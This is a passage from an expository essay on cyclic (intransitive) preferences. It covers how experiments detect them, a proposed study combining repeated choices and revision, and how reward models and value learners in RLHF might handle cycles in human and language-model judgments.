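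average of *S* = ∫₀^∞ [P(*S* > *s*) − P(*S* < −*s*)] d*s*.

Each value of *s* corresponds to a deadline. If her pull toward x or y is stronger than *s*, she chooses that option before the deadline. So if she has chosen x at least as often as y by every possible deadline, the bracket is never negative and she must prefer x or be indifferent. If she has also chosen x more often than y by some deadline, she prefers x. The argument assumes nothing else about the shape of the noise.

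The woman with changing rankings shows why speed matters. Suppose that the pull depends on how many places apart A and B are in her current ranking:

| Ranking at the time | Her choice | Places apart | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 1 | Slower |
| C, A, B | A | 1 | Slower |
| B, C, A | B | 2 | Faster |

She chooses A more often, but her fastest choices are all B. The test therefore doesn't classify her as preferring A or count the cycle in her majority choices as a cyclic preference.

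Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments on transitivity. In one, by Clintin Davis-Stober and others, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the other, by Tobias Kalenscher and others, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner.

| | Davis-Stober experiment | Kalenscher experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the test revealed a preference | 57% | 77% |
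| Possible cycles in which it revealed every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Cyclic preferences among those | 19% | 14% |
| Majority cycles that the test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The last row gives the share of cycles that the test confirms as cyclic preferences. The others are undetermined, because the test can't show that a cycle was noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. They also say that their results settle the debate about whether cyclic preferences exist.

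This claim is stronger than the data allow. The proof assumes that we know how often a person would choose each option by each deadline, but the researchers had to estimate this from limited answers, and the procedure they describe makes no allowance for chance. If someone is indifferent between two lotteries and flips a coin each time, one lottery will lead or tie at every moment about 35 percent of the time over 20 answers, the number per pair in the Kalenscher experiment. Without the researchers' smoothing of the response times, the test would report a preference in those cases. The 77 percent it found is well above this, so most of the preferences are probably real, but some of the confirmed cycles may be due to chance.

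Speed may also reflect something other than strength of preference, since someone who always looks at the prize first may answer quickly out of habit. Conclusions about the same people also vary with the method. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite two other analyses of the 30 people in the Kalenscher experiment. In one, models that allow intransitive preferences fitted seven people best, and in the other, such a model fitted 14 well.

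The confirmed cycles often involved a series of small trades. In the Davis-Stober experiment, one common cycle used these lotteries, each of which pays nothing if it loses:

| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $22.89 | 9 in 24 | $8.58 |
| Q | $21.62 | 10 in 24 | $9.01 |
| R | $20.35 | 11 in 24 | $9.33 |

People gave up $1.27 of the prize for a slightly better chance when they took Q over P, and made the same trade to take R over Q. But then they took P over R. Where the test revealed all three preferences, they formed this cycle 58 percent of the time. In the Kalenscher experiment, some common cycles ran the other way, with people favoring the larger prize in small trades and the better chance in large ones, which is the method Tversky's gambler described.

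These cycles have the best evidence of being more than noise, but people in Ohio and Bonn saw different ones. Neither revision stage included a chain of small trades between lotteries with a single prize. Participants in the Davis-Stober and Kalenscher experiments made such cycles repeatedly, but the researchers who reanalyzed the data could not ask them whether they stood by those choices.

### A study that would do both

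Tversky came closest to combining the two approaches, but he didn't invite his participants to revise. A combined study would first establish that a person's cycle is stable and then show it to her.

The researchers could ask about each pair 20 times over several days and count a cycle as stable if a participant made each of its three choices at least 15 times. Someone flipping coins would pass this test about once in 56,000 attempts. The threshold also helps distinguish a stable cycle from switching between rankings. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if a participant only switches between rankings, the rates at which she makes those choices can't add up to more than 200 percent. Three rates of 75 percent add up to 225. Someone whose true rate for each choice is two thirds could still pass by luck about 3 percent of the time, so the researchers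 should repeat the test with new answers. Response times would provide a further check.

The study should include several kinds of items, because people may have different reasons for each:

- a chain of small trades, for people who ignore small differences
- a triple like the second one in Bonn, with the payments lined up so that people can anticipate regret
- a price list, on which nobody has an obvious reason to choose in a cycle

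At the revision stage, each person would see how often she had made each choice, for example that she took P over R in 17 of 20 cases. People with stable rankings would see the same kind of screen, as a placebo. The researchers would ask each person whether she agrees with transitivity and, separately, whether she wants a rule to choose for her. The answers would split the group that the Ohio method leaves out and the Bonn method calls intentional. The researchers should publish the number of people who gave each combination of answers, so that readers can apply either method of counting.

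If people gave up their cycles on the price list but kept the ones that regret could explain, and rejected transitivity because of regret, that would be strong evidence for deliberate cycles. If they gave up stable cycles of every kind and still chose transitively weeks later without a reminder, that would be new support for the view that cycles are mistakes. If their new rankings were unrelated to how often they had made each choice, that would suggest that revision had created the rankings.

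Finding enough people with stable cycles would be harder than getting them to repeat their choices, since participants in such experiments have already made hundreds of choices. If one person in ten had a stable cycle, 400 recruits would give about 40 people to question. If half of those 40 stood by their cycles, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

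## Which choices to trust when inferring what a person values

Until someone runs such a study, anyone who acts on other people's choices has to decide what to do with a cycle. A financial adviser may find one in a client's answers about risk, and a regulator may find one in a survey. The same problem arises for value learners, which are systems that infer what a person values from their choices or judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, companies pay people to compare pairs of chatbot answers. They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward model cannot learn a ranking that fits all three choices.

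### What one cycle tells a value learner

The standard choice for a reward model, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option x a single value u(x) and assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another rises with its advantage in value:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Two options with equal values each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one option's value is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, to 88 percent.

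Suppose a woman chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Under this model, the odds of her three choices always multiply to 1, because the differences in value cancel out around the cycle. Two of the choices can therefore be likely only if the third is unlikely. If the odds are 4 to 1 that she chooses A over B, and also 4 to 1 that she chooses B over C, then the odds that she chooses C over A are 1 to 16. The probability of the whole cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/17, or about 4 percent. If she values all three options equally, the probability is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, which is the highest possible. The learner therefore infers that she doesn't care which option she gets.

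That is correct if she was flipping coins but wrong if she has a ranking and slipped once. Even then, a learner that allows for slips does no better. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for all six rankings and assigns probability *e* to an error on each question. After the cycle, each of the three rankings that reversing one choice could produce has probability (1 − *e*)/3, and each of the other three has probability *e*/3. Each option comes first in one ranking from each group, so its probability of being her favorite is still one in three, the same as before she answered.

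If she revises a choice, the learner does get a ranking, and the choice she reverses determines which one. Three consistent answers would push the fitted values infinitely far apart, so modelers usually add a penalty for extreme values. One common penalty subtracts half the sum of the squared values from the logarithm of the likelihood, which gives these results:

| What the learner records | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Ranked first |
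|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| She reverses C over A | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | A |
| She reverses A over B | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | B |
| She reverses B over C | 0 | −0.59 | 0.59 | C |
| The cycle, with A over C as an extra answer | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | A |

In the last row, the learner treats her revision as one more answer instead of a correction. A still comes first, but by less than half the margin.

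### When she keeps the cycle

If a woman really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values for the three options can fit her choices. If she makes each of these choices 17 times out of 20, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the options equal values and predicts that she will make each choice 10 times out of 20. A model that gives each pair its own probability, 85 percent here, makes her 60 answers about 11 million times more likely. After a single cycle, the better fit of such a model is no evidence against a single scale, because the model has three free numbers to explain three answers. A learner therefore needs repeated answers before it has reason to abandon a single scale.

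Huang and colleagues propose a model that scores pairs of options while still giving each option a value, u. The score of x against y is u(x) − u(y) plus a term that can favor A over B, B over C and C over A. In the simplest version, each option is also a point on a circle, and the extra term depends on the sine of the angle from one point to the other. If A, B and C have equal values and are spaced 120 degrees apart, the sine is 0.87 for each option against the next. Doubling the sine gives a score of 1.73, which corresponds to an 85 percent chance, as in the example.

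The circle alone would not be enough. Suppose she also likes a fourth option, D, better than all the others. Wherever D sits on the circle, its scores against A, B and C add up to zero, so it cannot beat all three. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions doesn't fully solve this, because for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single option. With the values included, D can beat all three because it gets a high value.

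Using only the values and discarding the circular part as noise can contradict more of her choices than necessary. Suppose her scores are 3 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. Averaging each option's scores, including 0 against itself, gives values of 0.67 for A, 0 for C and −0.67 for B. The ranking A, C, B contradicts two of her three choices, but she could end the cycle by reversing only one.

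On a standard set of comparisons, the combined model predicted people's preferences better than the Bradley–Terry model did, by 1.23 percent with one small language model. Huang and colleagues single out its results on ties, so part of the gain may come from handling near-equal answers. Better prediction doesn't show that any rater would stand by their intransitive choices.

### Four ways to handle the conflict

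An adviser, regulator or value learner can choose among four main policies. How each one fails depends on which view of intransitive cycles is correct.

| Policy | If cycles are mistakes | If some cycles are deliberate | If revising creates preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust first choices | Slips count as values unless she answers many times | A single scale turns her cycle into indifference, so the learner must score pairs | The answers depend on how the learner first asked |
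| Trust revised choices | Works if she can tell which choice was the slip | Fails if the revision screen presses her for a ranking | The learner records a ranking that its own question helped to produce |
| Use only choices that never conflict | Sound choices go out with the slip | Choices that she means go out | Arbitrary answers stay in if they happen to agree |
| Ask, and accept a refusal to revise | Tired or confused people look deliberate | Works if the learner scores pairs | Her refusal may be as new as a revision would be |

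The case for trusting first choices gets stronger as they accumulate, because slips tend to cancel out. Choices can also convey more than explanations. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared writing a prompt with making choices as ways for people to tell an AI agent what they want. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as a prompt did. The advantage of choices was largest among people who showed more of the patterns that Allais elicited from Savage. A learner that ignored choices because they violate an axiom, and relied on what people wrote, would lose the most information about these people. But prediction is a limited test, since an agent can predict a choice that the person would take back.

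Benjamin and colleagues favor revised choices, arguing that they are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors. They admit that getting partway to this ideal might not be an improvement, though they found no sign of reversals within a session. They estimate that revision reduced the variance of people's errors by 70 percent but did not systematically change how cautious people were on average. If that is right, a policymaker who sets one default for a large group might reach much the same answer from the original or the revised choices, while an adviser to a single client might not. However, the estimate assumes that everyone's true preferences fit expected utility theory, so removing a deliberate cycle also counts as reducing error.

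A policy of using only choices that never conflict, applied literally, discards every choice in a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a less drastic rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Roughly, they count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the woman's three choices are the only evidence, this rule still ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. But they show that the rule produces no cycles under weak assumptions, and in this case the cycle disappears if she also chooses from all three options at once. Suppose she takes A. She has then chosen A when C was available, so C no longer counts as better than A. B doesn't either, so an adviser can recommend A without asking her to disown any choice.

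The rule never overrules a choice, which makes it attractive to anyone who thinks that cycles can be deliberate. It also requires no hidden ranking. Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly by what people choose, because attempts to infer or measure well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties. But the rule often gives no answer. If A becomes unavailable, it recommends B over C, but if only A and C remain, it recommends neither. Her choice from all three may also be a mistake.

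In *Which choices merit deference?*, João Ferreira argues for trusting confirmed choices, meaning those that people say they would want to repeat at the time their welfare is evaluated. He considers these more reliable than choices that stay the same across contexts or choices that people make for reasons. This standard suits the policy of asking. A cycle can pass the test, because a person can confirm each of its three choices. The test also doesn't require that the person held the preference earlier, so it is compatible with the view that people construct preferences. But confirmation may be unreliable, because people in choice blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made.

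### When an economist may set a choice aside

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) argues that regulators should start with a working presumption in favor of respecting people's choices. Bernheim and colleagues describe how economists decide when to depart from such a presumption. Economists begin with all of a person's choices, remove those that some test identifies as unreliable, and infer what she values from the rest.

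These tests can rule a choice out but can't show that it is good, because each detects only particular faults. A test that misses many poor choices can still be useful, since an economist can combine it with others. A test that wrongly flags good choices does more harm, especially if a government then uses the result to overrule what people freely chose.

Bernheim and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a decision can go wrong:

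- The person misunderstands her options or what they lead to.
- She understands them but fails to pick the one that best serves her aims.
- She pursues the wrong aims.

They doubt that evidence could ever show the last of these to be true of someone who understood the problem and chose well by her own standards. The microscope buyer could have misunderstood her options, but the woman who minds large regrets knew every payment. Calling her choices faulty would mean telling her that regret should not matter to her.

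Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish mistakes from choices that could be improved. The employer who ignores small differences in test scores may save effort that matters more to him than an occasional poor hire. If so, his shortcut is not a mistake, even though someone with more time could choose better for him.

Bernheim and colleagues list violations of axioms among the tests that economists have used to decide which choices to trust. A cycle of three choices doesn't show which one is faulty, so an economist who applies this test has to discard all three. She doesn't have to claim that all three were wrong, because a choice can be an unreliable guide to what a person values without being wrong. But if a single slip caused the cycle, two of the three choices were discarded needlessly, which Bernheim and colleagues consider worse than keeping a faulty choice. A cycle is therefore a good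 reason to check each choice for a misunderstanding, but a weak reason to discard any of them.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Researchers who wanted machines to learn values from behavior met a general form of this problem almost a decade ago. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. To find out what she values, it must separate her values from the way she acts on them, including her errors. They proved that any set of values at all fits her behavior, given a suitable account of how she acts. Three trivial accounts always work:

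- She is perfectly rational and values exactly what she does.
- She does the worst thing by her own lights every time and values the opposite.
- She values nothing and follows a fixed routine.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't help here, because the trivial accounts are among the simplest. Any sensible account of a person's values and errors also has a counterpart that reverses all the values and is about equally simple. They concluded that a learner needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone.

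This result also applies to a revision stage, because her answers there are more behavior. When she changes a choice and calls it a mistake, her statement counts as evidence only if we assume that considered answers reveal more about her values than quick ones. Most people would accept that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. The three views of cycles differ partly over how far the assumption about considered answers holds.

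### Removing cycles without asking

Some AI researchers assume that cycles are mistakes. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) write that people often choose in cycles although they fully agree with transitivity, and attribute this to limited comprehension. They warn that an AI system trained to match such choices would copy people's confusion instead of serving their interests. But many people in Bonn kept their cycles and did not want the transitivity axiom, which is hard to reconcile with full agreement.

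Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that makes cycles impossible. After each answer, the learner works out what follows by transitivity and never asks about those pairs. Applied to the woman with the cycle, the method gives a result that depends on the order of the questions:

| Pairs the learner asks about | Pair it fills in | Ranking it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over C | A, B, C |
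| B or C, then C or A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C or A, then A or B | C over B | C, A, B |

The method saves questions, and it loses nothing when a person has a settled ranking and answers without mistakes. For anyone else, it produces a firm ranking without collecting the answer that would have contradicted it. Since no conflict comes up, the person has no chance to revise her choices or refuse to.

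Another approach repairs the data after collection. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that looks for cycles and near ties among ratings of similar answers. If a cycle contradicts a reward model that the researchers have checked against human-verified examples, they correct the conflicting judgments or give them less weight. The reward model gives them a reason to change one judgment rather than another, which transitivity alone does not. But that reason comes from other judgments, so the procedure may replace a rater's unusual but sincere view with a more common one.

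### Asking raters again

Cycles can be common in such data even if few raters have cyclic preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Someone with fixed preferences who errs independently on one judgment in five would also agree with herself 68 percent of the time, and by the earlier formula she would make a cycle in 16 percent of triples. The researchers tested their models only on pairs that people had called "much better" or "much worse", because milder judgments were less consistent. This should remove many cycles that come from near-indifference, but it also removes weak preferences that people really hold.

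Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, want researchers to test whether ratings express preferences before combining them. They sort ratings into four types and propose a different treatment for each:

| Type of rating | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The rater has no view and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| The rater forms a view on the spot | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
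| The answer reflects a fault in the question or the procedure | Fix the procedure or screen raters |
| The rater has a real preference | Use it, and represent disagreement between raters |

To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues look for answers that stay the same over time, across wordings and in different orders, and that agree with the person's actual choices. None of this requires transitivity, so a woman who repeats the same intransitive choices under every wording could count as having real preferences. When they removed the least consistent raters from two existing collections of ratings, the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that it matters a great deal whose answers are counted, but not that the remaining raters were right.

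Other researchers want raters to think harder when they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences, and that the resulting errors entered reward models without showing up in the usual quality measures. It recommends asking raters how confident they are, checking their judgments for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose. The study of improvable choices found that confidence is a doubtful guide. Stating criteria first is more promising for cycles, because a rater who has said that the better answer is the one that wins on most criteria has already given a reason for any cycle that rule produces.

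*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a chatbot to guide people through a dialogue about what they want from an AI system. It treats preferences as something people form through reflection. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends recording people's first judgments and returning to them after people have seen the consequences of the advice they took. By then they have learned new facts, so a change of mind does not show that the first judgment was mistaken. A system meant to serve them now can still use the later answer.

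If people form preferences as they answer, a system that asks them questions also affects what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe elicitation as an intervention and propose limits on how far a system may change people. One limit, reflective endorsement, is that when a person looks back at the end of the interaction, the system must have kept her dissatisfaction below a set tolerance. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative.

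Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a mathematical sketch, not an experiment, and cycles create a problem for it. If the woman ends up with cyclic preferences, she will prefer an available alternative to whatever she received. With a tolerance close to zero, no course of action would be acceptable. The system could meet the limit by persuading her to give up her cycle, but it would then be producing the endorsement it is supposed to earn. The limits they also want on manipulation would have to rule this out.

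Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter test by Carroll and others, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. They object that this test would often favor doing nothing. Using only choices that never conflict has the same drawback, since it makes mistakes unlikely but leaves the system little to act on.

### Cycles that belong to no one

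All of these ways of asking assume that a single person made the cycle. Reward models usually combine the judgments of many raters, whose majorities can form a cycle, as the three siblings' did. If three raters held the siblings' rankings and each judged every pair, the Bradley–Terry model would assign equal values to the house, the land and the cash. The model would treat the raters as indifferent, although they have firm and opposed preferences. Showing any of them the cycle would be pointless, because her own choices were consistent.

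Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that something similar happens in chatbots, which learn from text by millions of authors and feedback from many raters. They asked seven language models to make the same comparisons many times, varying the order and wording. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the answers, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better.

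Chawla and colleagues also applied their method to human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They estimated the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings among the respondents. But the number of rankings doesn't always reflect the number of value systems. It took nearly five rankings to account for one language model's answers about which of two American cities had more people, a question with a correct answer.

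Pairwise comparisons may not reveal whether raters disagree. Suppose half of a large group ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If each rater judges one pair, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, their preferences cannot be recovered from pairwise comparisons alone, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. In the example, such rankings would show that nobody puts B first. If researchers also record who made each judgment, they can find the cycles in one person's choices and show them to that person.
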